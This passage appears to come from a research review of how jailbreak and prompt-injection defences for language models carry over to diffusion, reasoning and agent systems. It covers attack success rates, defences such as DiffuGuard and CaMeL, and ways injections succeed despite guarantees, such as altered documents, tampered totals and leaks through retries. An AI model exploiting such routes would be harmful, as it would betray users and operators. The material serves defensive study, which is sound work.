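Exam designers have long predicted results on a long test from a short one with item response theory, which estimates how able each candidate is and how hard each question is from the same set of results. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, treat models as candidates, prompts as questions and safe responses as correct answers. The probability that model m responds safely to prompt j is

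P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(j) × (θ(m) − b(j)))).

Here θ(m) is the model's ability, b(j) is the prompt's difficulty, and a(j), called discrimination, is how sharply the prompt separates more able models from less able ones. For a prompt with difficulty 1 and discrimination 1.5, models of ability 0, 1 and 2 respond safely 18%, 50% and 82% of the time, respectively. The analyst estimates a and b from models already tested, finds the θ that best fits the new model's answers to a few prompts, and uses these values to predict the new model's results on the remaining prompts.

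Helm and colleagues compared their map with the simplest version of this theory, the Rasch model, which gives every prompt the same discrimination. With ten or more questions, the Rasch model predicted better than the map alone. The Rasch model uses only which prompts succeeded, while the map also uses the content of the answers. Combining both with the direct count predicted best. At five questions, the average error under the keyword judge was 10.8 points for the combination and 12.5 for the Rasch model.

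A single ability score summarises a model's safety poorly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that one factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' abilities, while three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Models that did well on two lists of harmful requests tended to do badly on a list of harmless requests that look harmful. A high ability score on the harmful requests may therefore come partly from refusing too readily.

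Choosing prompts by this theory helps most when only a few can be run. On three of the benchmarks, ten prompts chosen one at a time to suit each model estimated the full score with 18–34% less error than ten random prompts. With fifty prompts, random choice did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the same ranking of held-out models with at least 80% fewer prompts, on every benchmark where any short test could reach the paper's target. Even a correct ranking, though, doesn't show whether a model meets a standard.

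The estimates also depend on which models the analyst starts with. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly split their models into halves, the 25 AdvBench prompts that best distinguished between models in one half kept only 28% of that discriminating power in the other. Steadier fitting methods raised this to 68%. The researchers warn that prompts chosen for a short test may not remain informative for future models.

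Most published tables of defences contain too few models for either method. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) predicts scores on ordinary benchmarks from a small share of the questions. Its best method worked well with 30 or 50 measured models but poorly with very few. By that standard, PandaGuard would be large enough, with 49 models, but INFUSE compared defences on only five.

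### Size and capability

A developer often knows a model's size or general ability before anyone has attacked it. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested whether ability predicts attack success. They had language models attack 29 target models, in more than 600 pairings, and took the best result from four attack methods with up to 25 attempts per request. They measured ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

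Attack success depended on the gap between attacker and target. Write logit(p) for ln(p / (1 − p)), which turns a share into a number with no upper or lower limit. The gap is logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), and the middle one of their fitted lines is

logit(attack success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

For an attacker that scores 62%, this predicts a success rate of 68% against a target that scores 40%, 31% against one that scores 62%, and 9% against one that scores 80%.

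Four of the 29 targets, the three Llama 2 models and the small Llama 3 model, resisted attacks much better than their ability predicted. Panfilov and colleagues left these four out of the line above and suspect that unusually heavy safety training explains their resistance. Later Llama models returned to the general trend, so a forecast based on the early Llamas would have been wrong about the later ones.

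Newer models from other developers fitted better. A curve estimated only from Qwen2.5 models closely matched results on Google and OpenAI reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This is encouraging because both the developers and the training were new. However, Panfilov and colleagues had curves for several model families, and they could judge that the Qwen2.5 curve generalised best, as they report, only after seeing the results. The Llama 3 curve predicts lower attack success for the same capability gap. Someone forecasting for an unreleased model would have to choose between the curves without knowing how much safety training the developer had done. The new models were also more capable than every attacker, so the results tested only the low end of the curve.

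Model size predicts attack success less reliably when a model has had no safety training. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, mostly studied models trained for simple classification, such as recognising spam, and counted an attack as successful if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one. In the Pythia family, attacks on a film-review task succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On the spam task, however, attacks succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

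Model size was a better guide to the effect of a defence. When Howe and colleagues trained models on examples of attacks, larger models needed fewer examples but more computing power to reach a given level of resistance. Larger models also often kept more of that resistance against a different kind of attack. The models had at most 14 billion parameters and did mostly narrow tasks, so the trend may not continue to the largest current models.

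### A model's weakness and a defence's effect

The results from Howe and colleagues show that a method can predict how weak an undefended model is but fail to predict how much a defence will help it, or the reverse. Most of the methods above address the weakness of undefended models. Helm and colleagues predicted attack success on undefended models, and in their transfer experiment they chose a defence for each model without predicting the resulting attack success rate. Panfilov and colleagues gave every target the same protective prompt, so their curve describes models with that prompt and doesn't measure how much the prompt helped.

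An operator with a safety threshold needs the defended rate, and can estimate it by predicting the undefended rate and assuming that the defence changes it in the same way on every model. In item response theory, the simplest such assumption is that the defence adds a fixed amount to every model's ability. If all prompts have discrimination 1 and the same difficulty, and the defence adds 1.5, an attack success rate of 60% falls to 25% and a rate of 20% falls to 5%. But this assumption rules out the interaction described earlier. Adding a positive amount to every model's ability always lowers attack success, whereas SmoothLLM raised it on the Gemini models.

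To predict a defence's effect without that assumption, an analyst needs results with and without the defence on many models. PandaGuard reports these for nine defences. An analyst could check whether a model's position on the map, or its score on a general test, predicts how much each defence changes its rate. Either measure helps predict the interaction between model and defence only if its predictions are more accurate than a forecast that every model's rate falls by the average proportion.

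### Random models, whole families and whole classes

Researchers test a prediction method by hiding some models from it and comparing its predictions with the real results. The meaning of a good score depends on which models they hide.

| Hidden from the method | What the method still sees | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random models | Close relatives of most hidden models | Predictions for another model from the same mix |
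| Whole families | Models of the same kind from other developers | Predictions for a new developer's model of a familiar kind |
| Whole classes | Only models without the new feature | Predictions for a new class, if the change resembles the one tested |

Helm and colleagues, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, and Spagliardi and colleagues all chose which models to hide at random. Helm and colleagues' 79 models include GPT-4o and two dated versions of it. When one of these three is among the 29 hidden models, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the other two is among the 50 visible ones. The method can then predict the hidden model's result well from that of a near-copy, which will not be possible for the first model of a new kind.

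A prediction for a new class can also fail because the relation between a model's answers and its results has changed. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gives an example involving mathematical ability rather than attacks. In its most accurate method, a judge model compares how two models solved easy problems that both got right, and an analyst uses these comparisons to predict how a newer model will do on hard problems. The researchers calibrated the method on models from late 2024 and applied it to eight models from early 2025, when the first reasoning models in their data appeared.

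The average squared error was 0.24 for the three ordinary models and 6.20 for the five reasoning models. The method placed every reasoning model between 2.1 and 3.0 units too low on the ability scale. For a question with discrimination 1, an error of 2.5 units can mean predicting a 50% chance of a correct answer when the real chance is 92%. Hiding the models' written reasoning from the judge still left an average squared error of 3.37, so the extra text did not explain all of the error.

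Greater ability alone does not seem to make the method fail. In later periods, its error did not grow as new models surpassed the best old ones by wider margins, and on coding tasks it beat a simple average for all six closed commercial models tested. The researchers conclude that the arrival of reasoning models changed the relationship between how models solve problems and how able they are. Predictions about a defence could have the same problem if, for example, a new training method changed how models phrase refusals without changing how easily attackers get round them.

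A method that averages the results of the five nearest tested models also can't predict a rate higher than the highest of the five, so if every tested model has a rate below 60%, it will never predict 80%. It will also make a prediction however distant those five models are. An analyst can refuse to predict when the nearest tested model is too distant, or when several methods disagree. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) uses disagreement between predictors as one sign that a predicted benchmark score is unreliable. Neither check is reliable for a new class of model. An agent may seem close to tested models because it answers chat questions as they do, yet be far easier to attack once it has tools. Methods that learned from the same old models may also agree because they are all wrong in the same way.

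Helm and colleagues report no test that held out whole families or classes of model, although their data would allow both. An analyst could remove each of the 24 providers in turn and predict the results for its models from the rest, then do the same with all the reasoning models. Even if every prediction were correct, the test would cover only a few past classes, and with so few cases the bound on the error rate would be loose.

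A little data from the new class can make predictions much more accurate. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) tried to predict how the largest versions of GPT-3 and PaLM would score on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, from results on other models. This remained difficult, but predictions in such tests could improve greatly when the researchers gave the method a tenth of the results it was meant to predict. This suggests testing a defence fully on the first one or two models of a new class before predicting results for the others.

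### A forecast made in advance

When analysts test a method on old results, they can still choose the map, the curve or the number of dimensions that happened to fit best. A pre-registered forecast prevents this because its author publishes it before anyone has tested the new class. Suppose a company has tested a filter on models that read text and wants to claim that it will also protect models that take in speech. Its forecast would need to state:

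- which models count, for example the first speech model from each of five developers after a certain date;
- the exact version of the filter, the attackers and their budget, the judge and the test of usefulness;
- the expected attack success rate with and without the filter, each with a prediction interval, and the probability that each model will meet the standard;
- why the filter should work on speech, and a measurement that would reveal if that reason were wrong;
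- what result would count as a failure, and how the company will treat models it can't test fully;
- a simple rival forecast, such as the average result on the text models.

The rival forecast matters because a vague or easy prediction can come true without showing any skill. One common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the model meets the standard and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the company says 90% and the rival says 60%, they score 0.01 and 0.16 if the model passes, and 0.81 and 0.36 if it fails. The company therefore beats the rival by 0.15 if the model passes and loses by 0.45 if it fails.

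One successful forecast is still weak evidence for the method behind it. If a careful method's 90% intervals contain the result 90% of the time and a careless method's contain it half the time, one success multiplies the odds that the method is the careful one by 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8. Five independent successes would multiply those odds by about 19, but forecasts for five speech models released in the same year may all succeed for the same reason, and would then be weaker evidence.

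## What happened when defences met new kinds of model

Researchers designed most of the defences described so far for chat models that write their answers from left to right. Developers have since released diffusion models, which fill in an answer in parallel, and reasoning models. Several teams have tried older defences on both kinds. Most of these teams were also proposing a new defence, which affects how far their comparisons can be trusted.

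### Diffusion models and refusal training

A diffusion language model starts with an answer of a preset length in which every position is blank. At each step it predicts all the blanks at once, keeps its most confident predictions and blanks the others again. It can therefore fill in the end of a sentence before the beginning, and each prediction uses the text on both sides. The studies below used open models with seven or eight billion parameters: LLaDA, its successor LLaDA-1.5, Dream and MMaDA.

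Diffusion models looked at least as safe as ordinary models when tested with attacks developed for ordinary models. In *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran three such attacks with HarmBench requests, and all three succeeded less often against diffusion models than against GPT-4o. Tests designed for the diffusion architecture then found failures that the earlier attacks had missed.

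Even the results for inherited attacks vary widely between teams. The automated attack PAIR, one of the three attacks that He and colleagues ran, succeeded against Dream 11% of the time in *A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) and 96% of the time in *Beyond the Prompt* (Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026). The teams used different requests and settings, so it remains unclear how well this class of model resists inherited attacks.

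The change in architecture matters most for safety training. Developers usually train a model to answer a harmful request with a complete refusal, and earlier work on ordinary models found that this mainly affects the first few words of the answer. Jeung and colleagues looked for the same weakness in LLaDA by comparing its predictions at each step with those of its base model on 150 harmful requests. The predictions differed greatly in the first steps and much less soon afterwards, whether the model filled in the blanks from left to right, in order of confidence or at random. Safety training therefore has little influence on the rest of a harmful answer once part of it is written.

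Jeung and colleagues then gave three diffusion models further training on complete refusals. On one of them, LLaDA, the average attack success rate across five test sets fell only from 60.2% to 51.5%. The training helped with plainly worded requests, where the rate fell from 14.6% to 5.0%, but an attack designed for diffusion models still succeeded 79.6% of the time, down from 82.9%. On another, Dream, the success rate of the PAIR attack rose from 11.0% to 31.9%.

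The paper's own method, A2D, also trains the model on harmful examples but changes what it learns to produce. A2D blanks out a random share of a harmful answer, from almost none to almost all, and trains the model to fill every blank with the marker that ends a text. The model can then stop at any step, whatever order it fills the blanks in. This lowered the average rate to 6.8% on LLaDA, 9.1% on LLaDA-1.5 and 2.8% on Dream. LLaDA's mathematics score barely changed, from 41.4 to 40.6, whereas training on complete refusals had lowered it to 37.0.

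This is good evidence that A2D suits diffusion models better than refusal training does. It is weaker evidence that diffusion caused refusal training to fail, because Jeung and colleagues did not run the same training and attacks on an ordinary model. Results also varied between LLaDA and LLaDA-1.5, which its developers made from LLaDA using a training method called VRPO. In these tests, VRPO cut the average to 21.6% on LLaDA but only to 48.6% on LLaDA-1.5.

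### DiffuGuard

Li, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *DiffuGuard*, left the model's weights alone and changed how it fills in the blanks. They had noticed that when LLaDA received a disguised harmful request, words of refusal and words of compliance could both be likely at an early step, in different positions. Keeping only the most confident predictions tended to discard the refusal. DiffuGuard therefore adds some chance to the selection. At step n of N, it ranks each prediction by

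(1 − α(n)) × confidence + α(n) × a random number between 0 and 1,

where α(n) = α(0) × (1 − (n − 1) / (N − 1)). The random part is largest at the first step and falls to zero at the last.

The randomness has to fade because it makes answers worse. When Li and colleagues selected LLaDA's predictions entirely at random, the success rate of one set of disguised requests fell from 24.0% to 20.7%, but accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 74.7% to 63.9%. When the randomness faded, the requests succeeded 21.0% of the time and accuracy was 71.7%.

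DiffuGuard's second part checks the first block of the answer. It compares the model's internal state on the full prompt with its state on the bare harmful request, without the attacker's additions. If the two states differ too much, it blanks a random share of the block and has the model fill it in again, forbidding the words that were there before. Researchers running a benchmark already have the bare request, but an operator would first have to extract it from the prompt.

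Li and colleagues report that DiffuGuard and Self-Reminder together reduced the average attack success rate across four models and six attack sets from 47.9% to 14.7%. PandaGuard also tested Self-Reminder, an older protective prompt.

| Model | No defence | Self-Reminder | DiffuGuard | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 47.1% | 30.4% | 31.1% | 17.5% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 46.7% | 28.2% | 32.0% | 13.4% |
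| MMaDA | 62.7% | 39.7% | 40.4% | 18.3% |
| Dream | 34.9% | 34.0% | 7.6% | 9.4% |
| Average | 47.9% | 33.1% | 27.8% | 14.7% |

Self-Reminder, which was not designed for diffusion models, did slightly better alone than DiffuGuard alone on three of the four models. DiffuGuard did better on the fourth, Dream, where almost all the successful attacks were of two kinds designed for diffusion models. Self-Reminder left the success rates of both kinds at about 98%, while DiffuGuard cut them to 31% and 7%.

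Hazimeh and colleagues later compared DiffuGuard with their own defence, using a partly different set of attacks from the original paper's. On LLaDA, DiffuGuard lowered the average attack success rate from 63.3% to 46.1%, while Self-Reminder lowered it to 28.4%. DiffuGuard had cut one attack's success rate on Dream to 7% in the original paper, but in the later tests that attack succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 94% without a defence. Hazimeh and colleagues may not have set up DiffuGuard as well as its developers did, but an operator choosing a defence for Dream can't tell from the two papers whether to expect that attack to succeed 7% or 90% of the time.

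### How diffusion can help a defender

He et al. argue that generating text by filling in blanks can itself suppress harmful answers. GCG, an automated attack that relies on a model's internals, succeeded 16% of the time against LLaDA-1.5, compared with about 50% in earlier work on Llama-3-8B. While the model was generating some answers, words of compliance appeared and a refusal later replaced them.

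To explain this, they define the distance from safety, D, as 1 minus the probability that the answer is safe, and assume that every step multiplies D by some factor below 1. If an attack raises D to δ and 20 steps remain, each with a factor of 0.9, D ends at 0.9²⁰ × δ, about 12% of δ. When they sampled answers at each step for 100 harmful requests and checked them for stock safety phrases, the estimated D did tend to fall under the GCG attack.

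The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Under another inherited attack, the distance stayed high throughout, so the assumption doesn't hold for every attack. He and colleagues also made LLaDA-1.5 write from left to right in the GCG test, to match ordinary models, so the 16% doesn't measure how the model behaves in its usual order. Li and colleagues found that the earliest steps matter most. Forcing a word of apology into the first position reduced attack success more when they did it at an earlier step. Later steps may be able to undo some harmful openings but not others.

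Hazimeh and colleagues found a different advantage in diffusion models, which compute an internal state for every blank position before they write anything. These states give some indication of the coming answer. Their detector, ReFuse, combines two simple classifiers, one for the model's internal states on the prompt and one for its states on the blank answer. It refuses the request if a weighted average of their scores exceeds a threshold. On LLaDA, ReFuse cut the average attack success rate from 63.3% to 3.3% but raised refusals of harmless requests that look harmful from 12.2% to 15.6%.

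Researchers developed the idea behind the first classifier on ordinary models, and it also worked well on LLaDA, a diffusion model. Used alone, the classifier cut LLaDA's average attack success rate to 11.3%. Its main weakness was an attack designed for diffusion models, which still succeeded 63.4% of the time. The second classifier cut that attack's success rate to 6.3%, but PAIR still succeeded 30% of the time against it. An attack that received ReFuse's score as feedback achieved 11% of its harmful goals after nine rounds.

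ReFuse also worked when its classifiers were transferred between two related models. Classifiers trained on LLaDA gave an average rate of 2.6% on LLaDA-1.5, compared with 4.0% for classifiers trained on LLaDA-1.5. On LLaDA, classifiers trained on LLaDA-1.5 gave 4.3%, compared with 3.3% for LLaDA's own. LLaDA-1.5 is LLaDA with a little extra training, so these results support a claim about the next version of a tested model but not about diffusion models in general. On Dream, even classifiers trained for that model left the average at 13.2%, hardly better than Self-Reminder's 13.9%.

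### Reasoning models

Most reasoning models have the same structure as chat models, so engineers can install most chat defences on them without modification. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), developers generally make reasoning models by training chat models further, and the results are often at least as vulnerable as the originals. Unlike chat models, reasoning models produce a long stretch of working between the request and the answer. Harmful material can appear in the working even when the answer is safe, and a model that identifies a request as harmful at the start may still fulfil it.

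In *ReasoningGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested nine existing defences on two small DeepSeek reasoning models, one based on Qwen2.5 and the other on Llama 3.1. They used two attacks designed for chat models and two for reasoning models. The table gives the share of the Llama-based model's final answers that the judge rated fully harmful. ReasoningGuard is the team's own defence.

| Attack | No defence | Self-Reminder | Paraphrase | SmoothLLM | ReasoningGuard |
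|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (chat models) | 22% | 10% | 10% | 14% | 0% |
| PAIR (chat models) | 42% | 16% | 34% | 38% | 2% |
| AutoRAN (reasoning models) | 16% | 10% | 16% | 14% | 6% |
| Mousetrap (reasoning models) | 74% | 84% | 84% | 36% | 10% |

Self-Reminder more than halved the success rates of both older attacks, but Mousetrap's success rate rose from 74% to 84%. All these rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 attempts per cell. If so, chance could explain Mousetrap's rise, but probably not the contrast with PAIR. The model is the same in both rows, so the difference in Self-Reminder's effect must come from the attacks.

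Two of the chat defences also made the models much less useful. Across three tests of knowledge and mathematics, the Llama-based model averaged 70.2% with no defence, 46.6% with Paraphrase and 35.2% with SmoothLLM. Both defences alter the wording of a request, which probably does more damage when a problem depends on exact details. The model averaged 62.9% with Self-Reminder, which leaves the request intact.

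While the model is reasoning, ReasoningGuard inserts a short reminder to consider whether to answer at all. It uses the model's attention to place the reminder where the model stops restating the request and starts on the problem. It then samples several continuations and keeps the one that attends most to the reminder. With the reminder placed this way, the Llama-based model fulfilled 16% of the harmful requests in one collection, compared with 24% when the reminder came at the very start and 45% when it came after the first sentence. It also handled harmless requests much better than with the reminder at the start, which led it to mishandle many of them.

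In another of the team's tests, an older prompt, Self-Reminder, did nearly as well as ReasoningGuard. The test gave three further reasoning models plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak. On average, the models fulfilled 36.4% of requests with no defence, 24.2% with Self-Reminder and 23.5% with ReasoningGuard. Self-Reminder did better on one of the three, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which fulfilled 6.8% of requests with Self-Reminder and 11.4% with ReasoningGuard.

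ReasoningGuard needs access to the model's internals, so an operator can't install it on a closed commercial model. Liu, Wu and Sakuma (2026) designed a defence for such models in *Capability-Routed Guard*. They compared it with five other defences on Gemini 2.5 Pro, using HarmBench requests and five attacks designed for reasoning models.

| Defence | Lowest rate among five attacks | Highest rate | Average |
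|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 100% | 86% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 12% | 100% | 62% |
| SecurityLingua | 8% | 91% | 45% |
| IntentionReasoner | 3% | 94% | 44% |
| Answer-Then-Check | 9% | 95% | 44% |
| Goal Priority | 1% | 85% | 28% |
| Capability-Routed Guard | 0% | 12% | 4% |

Each of the five earlier defences worked well against at least one attack and badly against another. Llama Guard 3, a filter, cut one attack's success rate from 97% to 12% but did nothing against another attack that used encoded text. A filter does little against encodings that only the protected model can read. Goal Priority, a protective prompt, had the best average result of the five.

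Capability-Routed Guard uses a smaller helper model to work out what the user is really asking for and score the risk. The guard blocks high-risk requests before they reach the main model. For other requests, it removes any misleading material around the task and, if the case is ambiguous, limits the main model's reasoning. The helper then checks the result. Without this check, the success rate of the hardest attack rose from 12% to 26%. An attacker who knew the guard's instructions did no better than one who didn't, but Liu and colleagues tested only one attack that used this knowledge.

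The guard also kept attack success at 15% or lower on OpenAI's o4-mini and below 17% on DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max. Liu and colleagues conclude that it works whatever the target model's architecture. But all four models tested are reasoning models from 2025, so the results support a claim only about those models and perhaps similar ones. The team compared attack success under the guard and under the earlier defences only on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

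### Agents, images and mixtures of experts

An agent can do harm through an action even if everything it writes looks innocent. Rewording is one chat defence that has also been tested on agents. It did not worsen results for any model in PandaGuard's chat tests, but it brought no improvement on two of the five models that INFUSE tested as agents. The attacks and the helper models also differed, so the move from chat to agents is only one possible reason for the different results.

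A vision-language model accepts pictures as well as text, so a filter that reads only text will miss instructions in a picture. Safety training has carried over to images in at least one case. The *SecPO* model resisted injections hidden in images, though it was not designed to. MMaDA, the weakest undefended model in the DiffuGuard tests, also handles images, but Li and colleagues attacked it only with text.

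In a mixture-of-experts model, each piece of text passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. This shouldn't affect a defence that sits outside the model, and Capability-Routed Guard worked about as well on DeepSeek-R1, which has this design, as on the other models. The design could affect safety training, however, if resistance to attacks came to depend on a few experts. The DeepSeek-R1 result doesn't show how well safety training carries over. The clearest test would be to apply the same safety training to two models that differ mainly in whether they use experts.

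### Three explanations for a failure

A high attack success rate on a new model with an old defence could mean that the defence stopped working, that the new model was more vulnerable even without a defence, or that the attacks changed. Suppose attacks on an old model succeed 20% of the time without a defence and 4% with one, and a team then measures 16% on a new model with the same defence. The team would need further results to tell which explanation is right.

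| Explanation | Result that would support it | What needs fixing |
|---|---|---|
| The defence stopped working | The same attacks succeed 20% of the time on the new model without the defence | The defence |
| The new model was weaker | The same attacks succeed 80% of the time on the new model without the defence | The model, or the number of defences around it |
| The attacks changed | The new attacks also succeed 16% of the time on the old model with the defence | The defence, on old models too |

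In the second row, the defence removes four-fifths of successful attacks on the new model, as it did on the old one. More than one explanation can be true, and a full comparison needs eight results, one for each combination of old or new model, old or new attacks, and with or without the defence. None of the studies of diffusion and reasoning models has all eight.

| Study | Same model with and without a defence | Older and newer attacks on the same defended model | Older and newer kinds of model |
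|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Jeung and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hazimeh and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Newer only | No |
| He and colleagues | No | No | Yes, undefended |

The best-supported explanation is that the attacks changed, because four of the studies kept the model and the defence the same and varied the attack. For example, the Self-Reminder prompt could seem to fail on Dream in one paper and work well in another. It lowered the average attack success rate only from 34.9% to 34.0% in tests by Li and colleagues, but from 44.3% to 13.9% in tests by Hazimeh and colleagues. Nearly all the successes in Li and colleagues' tests came from the two attacks designed for diffusion models. Hazimeh and colleagues' tests included more inherited attacks, such as PAIR, whose success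 rate Self-Reminder cut from 96% to 6%.

He and colleagues address the second explanation by comparing undefended models. But GPT-4o differs from LLaDA in developer, size and training as well as architecture, so their results can't show how much of the difference is due to diffusion.

None of these studies properly tested the first explanation, which would require trying the same defence and attacks on an old and a new kind of model. For reasoning models, Wang, Zhang and colleagues could have done this with little extra work by running Self-Reminder and the four attacks on the ordinary chat version of Llama 3.1 8B as well as on the reasoning model based on it. If Mousetrap also got past Self-Reminder on the chat version, the switch to a reasoning model would not be the cause of the failure.

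For some diffusion models the comparison may be impossible, because an attack that exploits how the model fills in blanks has no counterpart on a model that writes from left to right. The operator then has to ask whether attackers could use such an attack. As He and colleagues point out, most earlier attacks designed for diffusion models need access to the generation process, which a commercial provider may not give its users.

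Failures may also be over-represented in published studies. A team that proposes a new defence has a reason to report that old ones fail, and little reason to write a paper if they work. In all five studies that introduced a defence, the team's own defence, or a combination that included it, had the lowest average attack success rate, at least among defences of its type. Suppose 100 teams each try an old defence on a new kind of model, and it fails for 20 of them. If 80% of the failures and 20% of the successes are published, readers will see 16 of each and may think old defences fail 50% of the time instead of 20%.

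## Defences designed so that security does not rest on the model

The older defences that researchers tried on diffusion and reasoning models all depended partly on how a model reads or writes text. A new kind of model may read or write differently from every kind already tested. For some harms, engineers can avoid this problem by building the surrounding system so that it can't carry out the harmful action, even if an attacker completely misleads the model.

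Suppose the harm is an email that takes private data to an address outside a company. If ordinary code checks every outgoing email and rejects all emails of this kind, the harm can't happen, whatever text the model produces. In the verdict written out at the start, e would be zero for this harm and M would include every model, even those nobody has built yet. But the argument covers only the harm the check describes, and the system may no longer be useful enough to meet the floor u.

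### How CaMeL works

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, the best-known system of this kind. CaMeL builds on the programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent's work between a model that has tools and a model that reads untrusted text. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison explains the system using the example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in their last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

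1. A planning model reads the request and turns it into a short program, written in a restricted form of the programming language Python. This model never sees the email or any other untrusted material.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools that it names. Here it fetches the last email.
3. When a step involves reading untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a second model, which has no tools. This model returns only a value in a set format, in this case an email address.
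4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it, and it copies those labels to anything computed from the value. Bob's address therefore carries the label of the email it came from.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a security policy for that tool. A policy might let the agent fetch emails at any time, but send one only to a trusted address unless the user approves.

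CaMeL's labels and policies fix a flaw in Willison's original proposal. Under that proposal, an instruction hidden in the email could make the second model return an attacker's address, and the agent would then send the planned reminder to the attacker. CaMeL's policy can block the reminder because the address came from an untrusted source.

### What the guarantee covers and assumes

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) splits CaMeL's guarantee into two parts. One is control-flow integrity, which means the agent acts only within a plan fixed in advance by trusted information, such as the user's request and the tool descriptions. Untrusted data may determine which branch of the plan the agent follows, but it can't add a branch. The other part is that every tool call obeys the security policies. Both parts should hold even if an attacker could choose every answer the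 second model gives.

CaMeL's guarantee assumes that the user's request is harmless. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, a short paper from a security company, Tallam and Miller (2025) object that an attacker may trick the user into submitting a harmful prompt. CaMeL also does not protect against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker.

The policies must also be right. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to write and maintain them. A policy that is too loose will allow the harm whichever model the agent uses. If a policy refers doubtful cases to the user, security depends on the user's attention, and people who receive many approval requests may start to approve them without reading them. The source labels can also be wrong, for example if the system trusts all internal email and the attacker works for the company.

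CaMeL's security also depends on its interpreter tracking data correctly. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports two gaps in this tracking. First, the interpreter labels a variable as secret when a secret causes the program to change it, but not when a secret causes the program to leave it unchanged. An outsider could then use whether an email arrives to learn, for example, whether a customer's bank balance exceeds some amount. Second, CaMeL retries after a policy blocks an attempt, but the code that handles the retries doesn't track labels. Each blocked attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, so enough retries could reveal all of it. These gaps exist whatever model the agent uses, but engineers can find and fix them by studying the code, without testing any models.

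CaMeL is an example of information-flow control, in which software labels data by source or secrecy and blocks it from going where its label forbids. The usual aim is noninterference, which for prompt injection means roughly that changing the untrusted data can't change the probability of any action that should depend only on trusted data. CaMeL has no proof of this property. Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and proved a version of noninterference for the whole language, with a computer checking the proof. Untrusted data can still affect whether a program finishes, and developers still have to label sources correctly and put checks on the tools that matter.

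### How attacks can succeed without breaking the guarantee

Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, tested CaMeL on a kind of injection that benchmarks rarely include. They started with 40 cases from AgentDojo's office tasks, none of which succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna even without a defence. They had a language model rewrite each case so that the injection concerned the user's own topic, took effect only under a stated condition, and was meant to change the content of the agent's actions rather than which actions it took. The rewritten attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defence and 2.5% with CaMeL.

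With 40 cases, these rates mean seven successful attacks without CaMeL and one with it. If the two set-ups were equally vulnerable, chance would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time, so the test alone is weak evidence that CaMeL lowered the rate. It is clearer that CaMeL made the agent less useful. The agent completed the user's task in 27.5% of the rewritten cases with CaMeL and in 90% with PromptArmor, which let three attacks through.

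The main text of the paper doesn't explain CaMeL's one failure, but an attack can succeed on a benchmark even when a guarantee about the agent's actions holds. In an example from Chang and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of an invoice, and an injection makes the agent report a total of $50 instead of $500. The agent takes only the planned action, so control-flow integrity holds, but a benchmark would rightly count the attack as a success.

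Garby and colleagues describe other attacks that can succeed even when the guarantee holds. They reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5. Without security policies, five of 622 attacked runs went wrong. In two of the five, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model had written a program with an option for every tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose any tool without adding anything to the plan. Control-flow integrity gives little protection when the plan permits almost everything, so without policies CaMeL's security still depends partly on the planning model. With policies switched on, none of 588 attacks succeeded.

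Two attacks were also counted as successful in the original evaluation of CaMeL, according to Garby and colleagues. In one, the user told the agent to pay a bill by following the instructions in a document, which the attacker had altered. Debenedetti and colleagues had excluded this case from the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's automatic scoring wrongly marked the quotation as a successful attack.

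The altered document also defeated the agent that Garby and colleagues built in LLMbda, accounting for both successful attacks in 1,296 runs. An information-flow rule can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one if both arrive in the same file. The agent can explicitly accept an untrusted value when the task requires it, and here it accepted the attacker's payment details. Without that ability, it blocked the attack but completed noticeably fewer tasks.

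### Systems of several agents

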